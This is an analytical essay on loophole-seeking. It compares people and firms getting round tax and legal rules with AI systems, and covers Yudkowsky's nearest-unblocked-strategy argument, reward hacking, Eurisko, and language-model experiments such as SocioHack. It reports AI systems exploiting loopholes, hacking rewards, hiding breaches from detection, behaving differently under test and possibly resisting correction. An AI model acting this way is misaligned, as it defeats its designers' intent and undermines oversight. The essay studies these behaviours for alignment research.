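Legal constraints include specific prohibitions, anti-abuse standards, and rules that make a substitute tiresome to use. In the 1970s and early 1980s, American doctors and dentists bought into partnerships that borrowed money to buy something like an alpaca farm, and deducted the paper losses from their other income. Congress responded by letting passive investors deduct such losses only from passive income. Investors could still deduct the losses from other income if they took an active part in the business, but ten hours a month working on an alpaca farm is a lot of time for a busy doctor.

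Transaction costs can make a loophole that works in theory fail in practice. The economist Joseph Stiglitz showed in the early 1980s that, in perfect capital markets, four techniques would let investors escape all tax on their investments and wages. In real markets, avoiding tax has drawbacks. For example, a foreign investor who owes 30 percent tax on American dividends can instead sign a contract with a bank that pays the same amounts as the shares would. But the investor then pays the bank a fee, bears the risk that the bank will fail, and has no vote at shareholders' meetings. An investor who wants to vote may therefore keep the shares and pay the tax.

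Fleischer thinks the complexity of such plans costs companies more than the lawyers' fees, which he doubts are usually enough to stop a plan on their own. Complexity makes it harder for shareholders to see what managers are doing. He cites research in which aggressive tax planning raised the value only of well-governed companies.

The same trade-off appears outside tax. Copyright law brought down Napster, a centrally run service for sharing music files. Gnutella's designers tried to avoid Napster's legal problems by building a network with no central owner to sue. Pollman recounts that Gnutella escaped liability but was unstable and performed badly. A successor, Kazaa, restored some central organisation, and its founders later sold it to a company in Vanuatu, which had no copyright law. Legal shops such as iTunes eventually overtook them all. Under the choice model, this happened because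 honest business had become worth more than the workaround.

Lawyers may reject a plan because they fear for a firm's reputation, which is a professional constraint, or because they think the plan is wrong, which is an ethical one. Fleischer regards both constraints as "almost trivial" today. Political constraints affect companies that need something from the government, such as approval for a merger, and do not want to lose goodwill over an aggressive tax structure. These constraints are weaker for well-connected companies, which can negotiate better treatment from officials.

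### Social licence and bundled laws

Pollman adds social licence as a constraint. A business has this licence if the people it affects accept its right to operate, and it can lose their acceptance while staying within the law.

Her main case is Uber, which treated its drivers as independent contractors and so avoided many of the costs of employing them. In 2017, after a series of scandals, London's transport authority refused to renew the company's licence. Uber won a shorter licence on appeal the next year, after accepting new local managers, an independent board and a system for reporting crimes. In 2018 New York limited the number of ride-hailing cars and set minimum pay for drivers, which raised their earnings by about 23 percent on average and reduced what Uber gained by treating them as contractors.

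The London case is weak evidence that loophole-seeking itself makes a company lose its social licence. The authority objected to Uber's record on public safety and to Greyball, a program that showed officials a fake version of the app to stop them gathering evidence. That is much closer to evasion than to avoidance. The New York case is better evidence, because the pay rule targeted the gain from the loophole, but the rule came only after Uber had grown to a size that investors valued at $69 billion. Pollman accepts that this constraint depends on publicity and may never operate if customers like the product.

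She also observes that a company can't choose a jurisdiction's laws separately. Facebook had run the accounts of 1.5 billion users from Ireland, where taxes were low. When the European Union tightened its privacy law, Facebook moved those accounts to its American headquarters, because it could not have Irish tax treatment without European privacy rules. A company that seems to have overlooked a low-tax jurisdiction may have rejected it because of its other laws.

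### Cheap legal advice from AI

If AI systems make legal advice very cheap, the cost of finding a loophole will be the first constraint to weaken. In the earlier worked example, a firm facing an expected penalty of 50 would pay up to 27 to learn about variant A. A business one-hundredth the size would pay only 0.27. If an adviser charges 1 for the plan, the large firm buys it and the small one stays honest. If the advice costs 0.01, both use the loophole. Cheaper advice would therefore mainly change the behaviour of small firms and individuals, since fees seldom stop large companies now.

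Software could also make complex structures easier to manage by keeping the records and explaining the structure to shareholders, but the foreign investor would still have no vote and the doctor would still have to put in the hours on the farm.

If software made court decisions easier to predict, legal risk would deter fewer firms with sound plans and more firms with unsound ones. Professional standards would weaken if clients could use software instead of a lawyer who might refuse to help, unless the software refused too. Fleischer's view implies that little would be lost, but Gergen's implies a greater loss because he thinks anti-abuse standards rely on advisers who respect the law.

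Politics and social licence would probably still discourage people from using loopholes, and might do so more strongly. A loophole that a million taxpayers use costs the treasury more than one that a few hundred use, so legislators have more reason to close it.

### How people judge a loophole

Experiments can isolate shame more cleanly than company data can. Children are useful subjects, because they exploit loopholes without professional advice.

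Bridgers, Schulz and Ullman (2021), in *Loopholes, a Window into Value Alignment and the Learning of Meaning*, surveyed 260 American parents about 425 children aged 3 to 18. In one loophole they described, a child told to stop jumping on a couch switched to another couch. The parents reported that 45 percent of the children were exploiting loopholes at the time and another 15 percent had done so in the past, typically every few days to every few weeks. The behaviour began at five or six, peaked at seven or eight and tapered off at nine or ten.

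Those ages are averages for the 62 children who had already stopped. They exclude children who were still using loopholes, so the usual stopping age may be later. The 40 percent who had "never" used loopholes include three-year-olds who may still start. In *Loopholes*, Bridgers, Glassman and colleagues also caution that the results depend on parents' memory and their ability to recognise a loophole.

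In one proposed account of when people look for loopholes, a listener first works out what the speaker wants. If doing it would suit the listener badly, the listener searches for other possible meanings of the words, gives more weight to the convenient ones, and acts on one of them. On this account, some loopholes go unused because people who are content with what a rule requires never look for them.

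Bridgers, Schulz and Ullman also tested whether people expect a loophole to have milder consequences than refusal. Fifty-five adults read stories in which a child obeyed a parent, refused or found a loophole, and rated the consequences from 0 to 3. They rated the expected trouble about 0.65 points lower for the loophole than for refusal, and thought the parent would find the loophole funnier. In a pilot, 20 children aged four to ten also expected the loophole to bring less trouble.

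Parece, Bridgers and colleagues (2023), in *Skirting the Sacred*, then tested whether this discount still applies when the act is wrong in itself. They gave 360 adults stories about adults who used loopholes. In a neutral story, a housemate tells Omar not to bounce balls in the kitchen, and he moves to the living room. In a moral one, a friend tells Finn to put back a package he took from a neighbour's porch, and he puts it back and takes a different one. The table shows how much more trouble participants expected the person to get into for using the loophole than for obeying, on a scale from 0 to 10.

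| Response | Neutral stories | Moral stories |
|---|---|---|
| Loophole | 4.3 | 5.1 |
| Open refusal | 5.4 | 5.3 |

In the moral stories, the difference in expected trouble between using a loophole and refusing was small enough that it could be due to chance. When another 150 adults had to choose which response would cause more trouble, they still mostly chose refusal. An estimated 15 percent chose the loophole in neutral stories and 32 percent in moral ones.

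Even in the neutral stories, the loophole avoided only about a fifth of the extra trouble that refusal would bring. The simplest version of the choice model assumes that it avoids all of it. That can be true in a court that reads statutes literally, but it poorly describes disputes between people who share a kitchen. An earlier study that Parece and colleagues summarise helps explain the difference. Participants judged acts that broke a law's purpose but not its wording to be both lawful and blameworthy.

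The participants predicted a reaction rather than deciding what to do themselves, and a request from a housemate differs from a statute. The researchers also chose which stories counted as moral. Finn's loophole robs the neighbour of a second package, so that harm, rather than a special dislike of moral loopholes, may explain the result.

### Rules that held

When a rule works, there is usually no lawsuit and no newspaper article. Suppose a country passes 1,000 rules and people get round 100 of them. If the press reports half of the failures but only 1 percent of the successes, readers will hear about 50 failures and 9 successes. They will conclude that about 85 percent of rules fail, when the true figure is 10 percent.

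Fleischer, who has studied loopholes closely, says that technical amendments to shut down abusive transactions are "dull but usually effective". Yudkowsky's "very often" suggests the opposite, and neither gives a count. Both could be right, since an amendment aimed at one known transaction differs from a first ban on a profitable practice.

To settle how often people respond to a rule by switching to a legal substitute, researchers would have to choose which rules to study before anyone knew how they turned out. They could list every new ban or penalty on a profitable practice that a group of legislatures passed in one year, and draw 200 at random. Before each rule took effect, they would record its purpose and ask people in the trade to name the closest permitted variant, estimate what it would earn, and say what penalties they expected for using it. Five years later, other researchers who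 had not seen those answers would measure the harm the rule was meant to reduce and classify the main response as obedience, exit, evasion or substitution.

If substitution were the main response to 60 of the 200 rules, the estimate would be 30 percent, plus or minus about six percentage points. The early answers about penalties would also test Yudkowsky's qualification. Since one failed rule on banks may matter more than fifty on shopping bags, the researchers should also report the money at stake.

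Some existing studies look beyond the people and firms that use loopholes. Kleven and Waseem counted the Pakistani taxpayers who stayed above a threshold as well as those who moved below it. The survey of tax executives drew most of its companies from a professional association's members instead of a list of known avoiders, and the parents reported on children who never used loopholes. Because these studies sample people or firms and not a random set of rules, they can show that many people leave a particular loophole unused, but not how often a new rule fails.

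### When the pattern is strong

Until someone does such a study, people's reasons for not using loopholes are the best guide to where substitution will be common.

People and firms use a loophole only when the gain is large compared with the cost of rearranging their affairs to qualify. The European multinationals that added staff to low-tax subsidiaries were those with the most tax to save. Professional advice matters because most people do not search the tax code for loopholes themselves, and an adviser can sell the same plan to many clients.

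People are also more likely to use a loophole when doing so brings little shame. In the survey of tax executives, retailers were more concerned about their reputation than other companies. Starbucks offered to pay about $16 million in extra British tax after protesters picketed its shops. A company that sells only to other businesses has less to fear from pickets. People also care more about some rules than others. Graham and colleagues quote a journalist who thought that lying to the tax authority causes less outrage than lying to shareholders, and the experiments suggest that people would have little tolerance for using a loophole in a rule against theft.

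Repetition makes a workaround more attractive by spreading its set-up cost. A plan that costs 40 to design and saves 3 per use loses money over ten uses but makes money over a thousand. Repeated dealings with the same regulator can have the opposite effect, because a firm that will need permission again next year has a reason to behave well now. A payday lender has more reason to use a workaround, because it makes the same loan thousands of times and, once licensed, seldom needs a favour from the state.

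## The argument from human economic actors to optimising machines

A payday lender looks for whichever legal loan earns the most, and programmers can write a program that searches in much the same way. Yudkowsky's Arbital page argues in five steps that if designers forbid bad plans one at a time, the program will keep turning to plans that resemble the forbidden ones.

1. Some people and firms respond to a ban on a profitable practice by moving to a close variant that the wording does not cover.
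2. They do this because they search for whatever serves their goal, and a slightly different practice often serves it just as well.
3. Rule-makers leave such variants open because the real world contains too many to list, and because nobody can fully specify what they value.
4. Some AI systems will search in the same way, in the same complicated world, for designers with the same difficulty.
5. Designers who add penalties one at a time will therefore keep meeting near variants, including new ones whenever the system becomes more capable.

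The conclusion rests mainly on the general claims about search. Yudkowsky mentions people only to illustrate that the theory holds in practice for "at least some pseudo-economic agents". The pattern therefore only has to exist among people, so his "very often" is stronger than the argument requires.

### One drug after another

Yudkowsky's main example is an AI that scores each plan by how happy it would make people. At first it organises files, tells jokes and helps landladies take out the rubbish. After the programmers give it more computing power, it starts planning to give people heroin. The programmers notice in time and subtract 100 points for any event in which the AI administers heroin. The table shows what happens next.

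| What the programmers penalise | Highest-scoring plan that remains |
|---|---|
| The AI giving people heroin | Give them cocaine |
| Every drug on a list of prohibited drugs | Invent a drug that is not on the list |
| The AI forcing any psychoactive drug on people | Build a separate machine to give people heroin |
| Any machine forcing heroin on people | Pay people to do it |
| Anyone giving people such drugs against their will | Advertise heroin so that people choose to take it |
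| AIs persuading people to use drugs | Go back to helping landladies |

The last patch seems to work, but the AI keeps becoming more capable until the programmers can no longer change its goal. It then finds a way to avoid using drugs, by altering people's brains to produce extreme amounts of their own opiates and looking after the twitching bodies.

Yudkowsky also puts this in symbols. In round i, the AI chooses the plan X(i) that scores highest on its goal U(i). The programmers add a penalty P(i), which is negative for the plans it covers and zero for all others, so the new goal is U(i+1) = U(i) + P(i). The best plan the AI can then think of looks acceptable. Once it can think of more plans, the best one is X(i+1), which closely resembles X(i) but keeps its full score because it falls just outside P(i).

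Several of these workarounds have human counterparts, such as the unlisted cannabinoids and the rewards on stablecoins. But the story is invented, so it illustrates the argument without adding evidence for it. Yudkowsky also allows that the story might end well if the AI kept checking new plans with its users, never deceived them and always let them edit its goal, though he would not want to rely on that.

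A firm can escape a fine by hiding the offence, but this AI's penalty is part of its own goal, so it loses the points for heroin whether or not anyone finds out. It gains nothing from evasion and can escape the penalty only through avoidance. Many real systems instead learn from rewards that a person or a program gives after checking their work, so they can gain by hiding a breach.

### Reward hacking and its human parallels

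Reward hacking is an AI system scoring well on its stated objective in a way its designers did not want. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) mentions a program that OpenAI rewarded for points in a boat-racing game. The program circled round the targets and never finished the race. Nobody had banned anything in that game, so the program's behaviour is closer to Goodhart's law than to loophole-seeking. Yudkowsky's "nearest unblocked strategy" is a narrower case, because it requires an earlier penalty.

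Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, compare reward hacking with the behaviour of companies. A company's reward is profit, and society wants it to maximise profit within the law. The company may instead hire a large team of lawyers to find loopholes, or break the law in ways nobody can detect. It may also lobby to change the law. Bengio and colleagues compare this lobbying to reward tampering, where an AI takes control of the mechanism that issues its rewards.

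Comparing machines to companies makes reward hacking easier to picture, but the comparison groups together avoidance, evasion and lobbying. Evidence that companies do one of these is not evidence that machines will do another. Many firms also leave tax savings unused, which suggests that companies are rather poor maximisers.

The security expert Bruce Schneier's 2020 essay *Hacking the Tax Code* treats tax law as a kind of software. It classes a drafting error in the 2017 tax act, which left some families of dead soldiers with surprise tax bills of $10,000 or more, as only a bug. A loophole is a vulnerability, meaning a flaw that somebody can exploit, and tax lawyers and accountants search the code for these vulnerabilities. Schneier asks what would happen if someone gave a machine-learning system all the world's tax codes and told it to minimise the tax owed. He expects it to find loopholes,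 because such systems' "only constraints are the rules of the system". He called the idea science fiction at the time, though "not stupid science fiction". Researchers have since begun to test language models on similar tasks.

Schneier's machine gets round laws that bind its owner, whereas Yudkowsky's gets round rules that bind the machine itself. Both tasks require skill at finding loopholes, but an AI could be an excellent tax adviser and still follow the purpose of its own instructions. Success at Schneier's task would therefore support only part of Yudkowsky's argument.

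### Does search lead to a near variant?

*Learning from Learning Machines* (LaCroix and Bengio, 2020) gives a mathematical reason to expect optimisers to press against their limits. In the simplest problems, where the goal and the limits are all straight-line functions, a best permitted choice always lies at a corner of the permitted region. LaCroix and Bengio also argue that if a company would earn more without a certain law, its best plan must lie at the edge of what that law allows. They take lobbying against regulation as a sign that this is common.

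The test fails in the earlier worked example. After two patches, the firm chose honest business, which earned 60 and was nowhere near the edge of the ban, yet it would have earned 100 if the legislature had repealed the ban. LaCroix and Bengio acknowledge that in more complicated problems the best choice can lie well inside the limits. Search leads to the best remaining option, which may or may not be near the edge.

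Firms stay close to a banned practice partly because they can reuse their equipment and staff. A program that compares plans from scratch has nothing to reuse, so its substitute may differ more from the banned practice than a firm's would, and designers are less likely to look for it. The brain-altering plan, for example, resembles heroin in its result but not in its method. A system that learns by making small adjustments to its behaviour is more likely to end up with a close variant of the penalised behaviour, because it starts from that behaviour.

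Even a simple search can find a way around a rule. Yudkowsky imagines an early chess program that keeps moving its queen to the right edge of the board for some bad reason. If its programmers forbid that, it may move the queen to the left edge for the same bad reason.

It is less clear whether today's language models search for ways to achieve a goal. Bengio and colleagues explain that training begins with imitating human text, which involves no explicit reward to maximise. A model could learn both loophole-seeking and restraint from that text, so the comparison with people would be more than an analogy. Later training with rewards brings the model closer to the optimiser in Yudkowsky's argument.

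### Can designers say what they want?

Chess has far too many positions to list, yet programmers do not have to patch a chess program endlessly, because they can define exactly what counts as winning. Trouble arises in one of Yudkowsky's rich domains only if nobody can define success completely.

Even a simple domain such as chess meets these conditions once a program is capable enough to consider more than the board. The computer scientist Stuart Russell points out in an interview that chess programs never consider bribing the referee or hypnotising the opponent because they are "too stupid" (Russell and Woodson, 2020). A more capable program would consider such things, and "win the game" would then no longer describe what its designers wanted.

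If designers could give a system their whole idea of what is valuable, Yudkowsky writes, they could tell it to avoid low-value plans and would need no other patch. He thinks they cannot, because a short word such as "low-value" summarises an enormous amount of detail. LaCroix and Bengio cite a mathematical result that supports him. Anyone can translate a deep neural network of a common type into explicit rules, but the number of rules grows exponentially with the number of layers. A judgement that people make by intuition may likewise have no short written equivalent. (The result concerns exact translation, so a short list could still be a good enough approximation for some purposes.)

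Designers may not need a complete list, however. In the choice model, a legislature has to close only the variants worth more than honest business. Similarly, patching an AI succeeds once the plan its designers want outscores every remaining bad plan. This cannot happen in the happiness story, because no amount of help with the rubbish would score as high as keeping people permanently drugged and happy. Patching is more promising for a system scored on its rain forecasts, because honest forecasting may already earn close to the highest score it can get, at least until it can alter the weather records.

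The claim that the problem gets worse as abilities grow depends on the same comparison. A more capable system thinks of better honest plans as well as better dishonest ones, and old patches fail only if the best new dishonest plan beats the best new honest one. Bengio and colleagues give a reason to expect this. When designers reward a measurable stand-in for what they want, pursuing the stand-in improves the real result at first, but beyond some point the score keeps rising while the real result gets worse. That point may come early when the goal is happiness and late when it is accurate rain forecasts.

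*Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) goes further and sets out an argument that restrictions on a sufficiently powerful agent fail by default, because the agent can micromanage the people around it. An agent with that much influence over its overseers would not need a gap in the wording of a rule, so evidence about how people use loopholes has little bearing on this argument.

### Designs that do not rely on penalties

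Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied to Yudkowsky on the same page. He thinks it unlikely that anyone will build a system to maximise one thing minus ad hoc penalties, "because that looks totally doomed". He argues that people who want something they cannot explicitly define will have to build a system that does not maximise an explicit definition. Christiano accepts most of Yudkowsky's reasoning but treats it as a reason to reject a whole type of design, and he expects reasonable researchers to do the same.

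Yudkowsky answered that he and Christiano might really disagree about whether advanced AI systems will maximise anything over a rich set of options. Christiano favoured "approval agents", which take the actions that an overseer would approve of. Yudkowsky bet that these would also turn out to maximise something once someone worked out the details.

Christiano's reply limits the argument to one kind of system, but it does not show that developers will avoid building that kind. Yudkowsky worries about short-term incentives to use patches, which quickly remove the immediate, visible problem. A commenter on *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches*, a post by the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong, observed that chatbots often had clumsy patches, such as a ban on a particular word. A word filter on a chatbot is very different from a penalty in the goal of a powerful optimiser, but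 such filters suggest that developers readily use patches.

Armstrong's post proposes that an AI learn general rules from patches, the specific bans people add after it makes mistakes. A cleaning robot rushes through its work and breaks a white vase, so its owner forbids it to break white vases. It then breaks a blue one, and later a red one. Armstrong would have the robot ask what all these patches are meant to prevent and conclude that it should not break vases. He hopes the method could generalise much further, so that from patches such as "Don't vacuum the cat" and "Don't use bleach on paintings", an AI might work out that it should not imprison small children.

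Armstrong himself warns that the system may learn to manipulate the people who write the patches. One reader argued that neural networks tend to learn simple explanations, and a rule about all vases is simpler than a separate rule for each colour. Another replied that the wrong explanation is sometimes the simpler one. For example, if people reward a robot by pressing a button, "reward comes from the button" fits all the robot's observations. In a later comment that appears to be his, Armstrong says he no longer really agrees with the post.

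*If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022) proposes a different change. Designers usually give a machine a fixed objective, but Russell would have it remain uncertain about what people want and treat their choices, requests and commands as evidence. A ban on heroin would then also be evidence about whether people object to other drugs. Suppose that giving someone cocaine is worth 10 if the person objects only to heroin, and −100 if the person objects to being drugged at all. An AI with a fixed goal and a heroin penalty scores cocaine at 10 and gives it to the person. An uncertain AI that assigns even a 10 percent probability to the broader objection scores cocaine at 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100, or −1, and withholds it.

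Russell reports that, in mathematical models of this kind, a machine that is uncertain about people's preferences has no incentive to stop them from switching it off. He also lists unsolved problems. People often act against their own preferences, so the machine may infer the wrong preferences from what they do. It may also gradually change people's preferences to ones that are easier to satisfy, which would be a loophole in the new design.

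### How contracts survive their gaps

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare an AI's reward with a contract between an employer and a worker. A complete contract would specify what the worker gets for every action in every situation, and economists accept that nobody can write one. Even a promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 leaves out what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten. Designers of AI systems face the same limits of foresight, cost and measurement, so Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield call errors in rewards "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

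"Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment" borrows the example of a robot that earns a reward for each box it carries across a room. If someone puts a vase in its path, the robot knocks it over, because breaking the vase does not reduce its reward. A worker paid only by the box walks round the vase. She knows that her employer could charge her for the breakage or fire her, that other employers might hear of it, and that she would feel ashamed. Courts and social norms in effect add a term about vases to her contract.

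This helps explain why people leave so many loopholes unused, and it limits what Yudkowsky can infer from human behaviour. Ohio's payday lenders ignored the purpose of the law in a setting where the court read the statute literally and customers kept coming. A robot that has only its stated reward is always in such a setting.

To solve this, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield want the robot to learn to predict whether the community would condemn an act, and to count the predicted condemnation as a loss, much as a person feels guilt. They prefer this to giving the robot a list of norms, which would have gaps of its own. For example, breaking the vase may be right if the boxes contain equipment that injured patients urgently need, but wrong again if those patients consider the vase sacred.

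Lowering a robot's score for acts it predicts people would object to would cover acts nobody had thought to forbid, but the robot would then be maximising a score that depends on its own predictions. A harmful act would keep its full score if the robot wrongly predicted that people would accept it. If the designers train the robot on people's actual reactions, it may also learn that acts nobody notices carry no penalty.

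### Differences between people and machines

Yudkowsky's concession that law-abiding people are poor analogies for algorithms does not explain how the two differ. LaCroix and Bengio defend the comparison between firms and learning machines at length. They adopt the common-sense principle that each difference weakens an analogy, but admit that they list no differences. Some differences make loophole-seeking more likely in machines, and others make it easier to prevent.

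Shame, fear of prison and concern for their careers help keep people from using loopholes, as do the cost of advice and the trouble of rearranging a business. A machine has none of these motives unless its designers build in something similar, and a program that can generate and compare thousands of plans avoids most of the expense and trouble. The company that runs the machine can still lose a lawsuit, but that risk affects the machine only through the company's efforts to control it.

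Designers can change a machine's aims. Chicago's council could raise the price of handing out plastic bags, but it could not make grocers want to use less plastic. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield note that human workers bring their own aims to a job, whereas an AI gets its aims from its designers, so in principle the two sets of aims should match. A conflict arises when the designers start training the AI on the wrong reward. They can normally correct the reward, but a sufficiently capable system might resist the correction or withhold information to prevent it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare this to a party refusing to give up a contract without payment.

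Designers can also run the same machine through the same situation thousands of times, change one word of a rule, and repeat the test before release. Ohio's legislature took ten years to replace one wording with another, and no legislature can rerun a year with the same lenders under a different statute. That is why it is so hard to say how often rules for people fail. Researchers can measure the failure rate for machines directly instead of inferring it from human behaviour.

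Such tests are informative only if the machine behaves the same way in ordinary use. Schneier recalls that Volkswagen's engineers programmed its cars to recognise an emissions test and to switch on the full pollution controls only during the test. The engineers cheated on purpose, but an AI system that can tell a test from ordinary use could produce the same misleading results without anyone having programmed it to.

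## Experiments on loophole-seeking in AI systems

A program called Eurisko kept winning a war game after the organisers changed the rules. A reader of Armstrong's *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* cited this as an early case of a machine getting round a patch. More recent experiments with language models repeat the cycle of patch and workaround many times.

### Eurisko's two fleets

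Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford, entered his program Eurisko in the 1981 national tournament of Traveller, a science-fiction war game. Each player spent a trillion imaginary credits on a fleet, under more than a hundred pages of rules. Eurisko simulated battles between fleets, kept the designs that won and drew general lessons from them. It began with about 20 large ships, as did most of the human players. It ended with 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons, and won the tournament.

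Lenat's *EURISKO* (1983) calls Eurisko's discoveries loopholes in the game that would be of little use to a real navy. For example, a hit on a ship's crew reduced it to the next lower power of ten. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and put 101 on board, so the first hit left 100, which was still enough to run the ship.

The organisers changed the rules for 1982 to remove such designs, which included banning the repair of damaged ships. Johnson (1984), in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own*, reports Lenat's recollection that the final rules came out about a week before the contest. Eurisko won again, this time mostly with very fast ships that had no armour. According to Lenat, the organisers then said they would end the tournaments if he won a third time, so he stopped entering.

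Eurisko's second fleet was nearly the opposite of its first, although the reader who cited the program described its new strategies as nearby ones. The general lesson that the best design is usually close to, but not at, an extreme survived the rule change. The large difference between the fleets fits the earlier point that a program with no equipment or staff to reuse can move a long way from a banned option.

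Lenat helped Eurisko win. Every morning he read its results, deleted the lessons he thought were wrong and rewarded the ones he liked, and he gave himself 60 percent of the credit. Both accounts also depend largely on what Lenat himself reported.

Eurisko could also exploit its own scoring system. Johnson describes a run in which the score of one of its rules of thumb kept rising because the rule was finding the most valuable new concepts and entering its own name as their creator. This was reward hacking, but it was not a legal substitute for a banned practice, because nothing had been banned.

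### Seventy-two simulated rule systems

Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, built SocioHack, a set of 72 simulated rule systems. Thirty-two come from real rules, on subjects such as insider trading, bankruptcy and airline tickets, that were later amended to close loopholes. The researchers removed those amendments and kept them as an answer key. They had a language model write 20 more systems around planted loopholes, and then rewrite those 20 as fictional worlds, such as a magical academy, so that a model being tested could not rely on what it had read about real institutions.

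The trained model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, reads the rules, a role and a list of points for different outcomes. In a system about social media, it gains a point for every thousand views and loses 100 if the platform suspends its account. Its instructions ask for a high score and do not mention loopholes. The model writes a plan in ordinary prose. A second model, Gemini-3-flash, works out what the plan would lead to, using rules hidden from the first, and adds up the points. Training then makes high-scoring kinds of plan more likely.

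When a plan succeeds through a loophole, the system writes a patch against it and adds the patch to the rules for the next round. A plan that breaks a patch earns nothing, so the model can gain only by avoidance, provided the checker detects violations. Each system runs for ten rounds, with six plans per round.

Over those ten rounds, the trained model rediscovered 61.25 percent of the historical patches, meaning that for each of these patches, at least one of its plans used the loophole the patch had closed. About 91 percent of the loophole plans for the real rules matched a historical patch. The table compares this with three methods that had the same number of attempts but did not train the model.

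| Method | Real rules | Planted loopholes | Fictional worlds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sixty plans at once, no patches | 53.8% | 44.2% | 60.6% |
| Repeated prompting with patches | 42.8% | 46.5% | 50.9% |
| Evolutionary search | 53.4% | 52.4% | 59.5% |
| Training with rewards | 61.3% | 52.0% | 52.1% |

Training helped on the real rules, but an untrained model that wrote 60 plans still found more than half of the loopholes in those rules, and it did better than the trained model in the fictional worlds. The model therefore had much of the ability before the experiment began. It may have read about some of the real loopholes, since they are public knowledge, but memory is a poor explanation for its results in the fictional worlds.

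In the airline system, a traveller earned one point for every dollar saved and 50 points for arriving. The model's plan included "hidden city" ticketing, booking a cheap flight to a more distant city and getting off at the stopover. It advised travellers to take only hand luggage, because the airline would send checked bags on to the final destination. It also advised them to keep their frequent flyer accounts off such bookings, which makes the trick harder for the airline to detect and is closer to evasion than to avoidance. The plan matched nine of the ten amendments in the answer key.

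Liu and colleagues then multiplied the points lost for bad outcomes by up to 20, so that the penalty for a suspended account reached 2,000 points. The model took longer to find its first loophole but still found most of the historical ones. Removing the penalties made little difference either. As in the choice model, a plan that never triggers a penalty is worth the same whatever the penalty is.

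Other defences did little better. On three of the systems, the researchers tried several ways of restraining the training, and the most effective one reduced the share of patches rediscovered from 70 to 57 percent. The model often refused when they asked it outright to hack a system and find a loophole, but it almost never refused when they gave it points to earn. When they asked it to review the loopholes it had found, it flagged only 37 percent as exploitative.

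### A hundred rounds of patching

In five of the systems based on real rules, the researchers extended the training from 10 rounds to 100.

| Rules | Different loopholes found | Training step with the best score | Historical patches rediscovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| US government purchasing | 46 | 50 | 80% |
| Airline tickets | 65 | 0 | 70% |
| Basketball salary cap | 12 | 36 | 30% |
| Drug patents | 64 | 12 | 70% |
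| Credit cards | 32 | 1 | 80% |

Liu and colleagues conclude that patching does not converge, because new loopholes kept accumulating. Many patches addressed the visible form of an exploit but not its mechanism, so the model could adopt the patch's language and keep using the exploit.

Patching looks more effective when judged by the scores. In the airline and credit card systems, the model never beat the score it had reached at or near the start. In the last round, no plans passed in four of the systems and 17 percent passed in the fifth, presumably because the accumulated patches had ruled out the rest. As with human rules, a patch is better judged by the harm that remains, and 65 loopholes do little harm if none pays better than honest business. The score of the best honest plan was not reported, so it is unclear whether the patches had done enough.

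SocioHack has other limits. All 32 real sets of rules had known loopholes, so the results cannot show how common loopholes are. A single model, Gemini-3-flash, simulated the outcomes, wrote the patches and judged the matches. Human checkers agreed with its matching in 93 cases out of 100, though two people judging the same cases independently agreed with each other in only 83. The simulation has no equivalent of a court that could strike down a plan under a general anti-avoidance law. The patches were all rules, so the experiment did not test standards.

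The experiment also used only small models. Four gave results similar to the main model's, rediscovering 46 to 52 percent of the historical patches, but all five are far behind the best systems of late 2026. A stronger model would probably find more loopholes. It might also be better at recognising what a rule is for, but the experiment cannot show whether it would act on that understanding.

### Ambiguous instructions

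SocioHack trained its models to score well. In *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes*, Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2025) tested models without further training by giving them a goal that conflicted with a user's request. In one test, a model had to keep as many gold rings as possible while complying with a user who asked for "some" of them. The model could exploit the ambiguity by handing over exactly one ring, which fits a literal reading of "some" but not what the user meant.

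Llama-3.1-70B did this in 318 of 480 trials, and Gemini-2.0-Flash did it too. Claude-3.7-Sonnet and the Qwen models usually gave more than one. When asked separately, all the larger models said that the user wanted more than one, so the difference was not due to misunderstanding.

The models that used the loophole gave away one item whatever its price and however many they had. A person might be more generous with paper clips than with sports cars, and might part more easily with one of 10,000 rings than with one of ten. Choi and colleagues also adapted 36 stories that Bridgers and colleagues had written for human participants, in which a boss, a colleague or a subordinate makes an ambiguous request. People's use of loopholes depends on who is asking, but the models' choices did not vary consistently with who asked. Some of the social restraints that keep people from using loopholes therefore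 seem to have been weak in these models.

A second test used rules of the form "A and B or C", which can mean either "A and B, or else C" or "A, and also B or C". Each rule appeared twice with the payoffs reversed, so a model that always read it the same way would get an average score. In a card game, several of the stronger models switched to the more favourable reading often enough to beat that average. Claude-3.7-Sonnet did so most among the commercial models, though far from every time. The same test with tax rates is harder to interpret. Many models said the government would prefer the client to pay less, and some of them reasoned that high rates can reduce revenue. A model that believes the government wants the client to pay less has no reason to think that choosing the lower tax defeats the rule's purpose.

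In all these tests, the researchers gave the models a selfish goal. The results show that some models will use a loophole to serve an assigned goal, but not that they have such a goal in ordinary use. Each model also answered only once, so it had no chance to learn that the user was annoyed.

### Inventing tax strategies

*Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?* (Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2025) reports a small real version of Schneier's thought experiment, in which a machine reads the tax code and looks for ways to pay less. For the paper, tax experts reconstructed 36 American tax strategies in enough detail for a lawyer to carry them out. Most came from the IRS's public list of avoidance transactions, which deliberately omits the details. Each strategy took the experts at least nine hours.

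The models were poor at spotting strategies that fail. The researchers changed one step in each strategy so that it could not work, then asked the models whether it was at least potentially viable. An expert would have rejected all 36 altered strategies. OpenAI's o3 accepted 12, Gemini 2.5 accepted 14, Claude 4 accepted 20 and an older model, Llama 3.3, accepted 31. When the researchers removed a step from a working strategy and asked for a replacement, the best models got it fully right slightly more than half the time.

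Two earlier models then had to write whole strategies, given only the client's situation, the goal and the relevant law. An expert graded each answer from 0 to 3, where 3 meant the strategy would work legally and commercially. OpenAI's o1-preview scored 3 on 11 of its 36 answers and averaged 1.47. Claude 3.5 scored 3 on 7 and averaged 1.23.

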